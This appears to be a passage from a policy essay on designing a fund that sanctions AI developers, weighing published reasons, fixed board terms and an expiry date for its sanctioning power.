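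Published reasons make a false justification easier to expose. Lin could compare the Pentagon's memo with what Trump and Hegseth had posted, and the difference helped Anthropic win. But a fund that publishes its reasons may provoke the company's home government or have to defend itself in court. It may also have to leave out its best evidence if that would show others how to misuse a model. The fund could reduce this last problem by publishing a summary and giving the rest to a parliamentary committee, though other investors would then be less informed.

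Fixed terms for board members slow down a government that wants different decisions. If a board has seven members who serve seven years each, and one seat falls vacant every year, a president who fills every vacancy needs four years to appoint a majority. This protection works only if courts stop the president from dismissing members early. It also delays a new government that wants to correct a bad policy, and it keeps incompetent members in office until their terms end.

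An expiry date forces parliament to review the fund. If the fund's power to punish developers lapses after ten years, a later government can't turn that power to another use unless parliament renews it. However, the sanction gets weaker as the date approaches. In the earlier example, exclusion by a fund of Norway's size took about $8 billion off the value of a $4 trillion developer, assuming the exclusion lasted thirty years. With five years left, the loss would be about $1.4 billion, and a developer that expected parliament not to renew the power could wait for it to lapse. Parliament could avoid this by stopping only new sanctions at the expiry date and letting existing ones run their full course.
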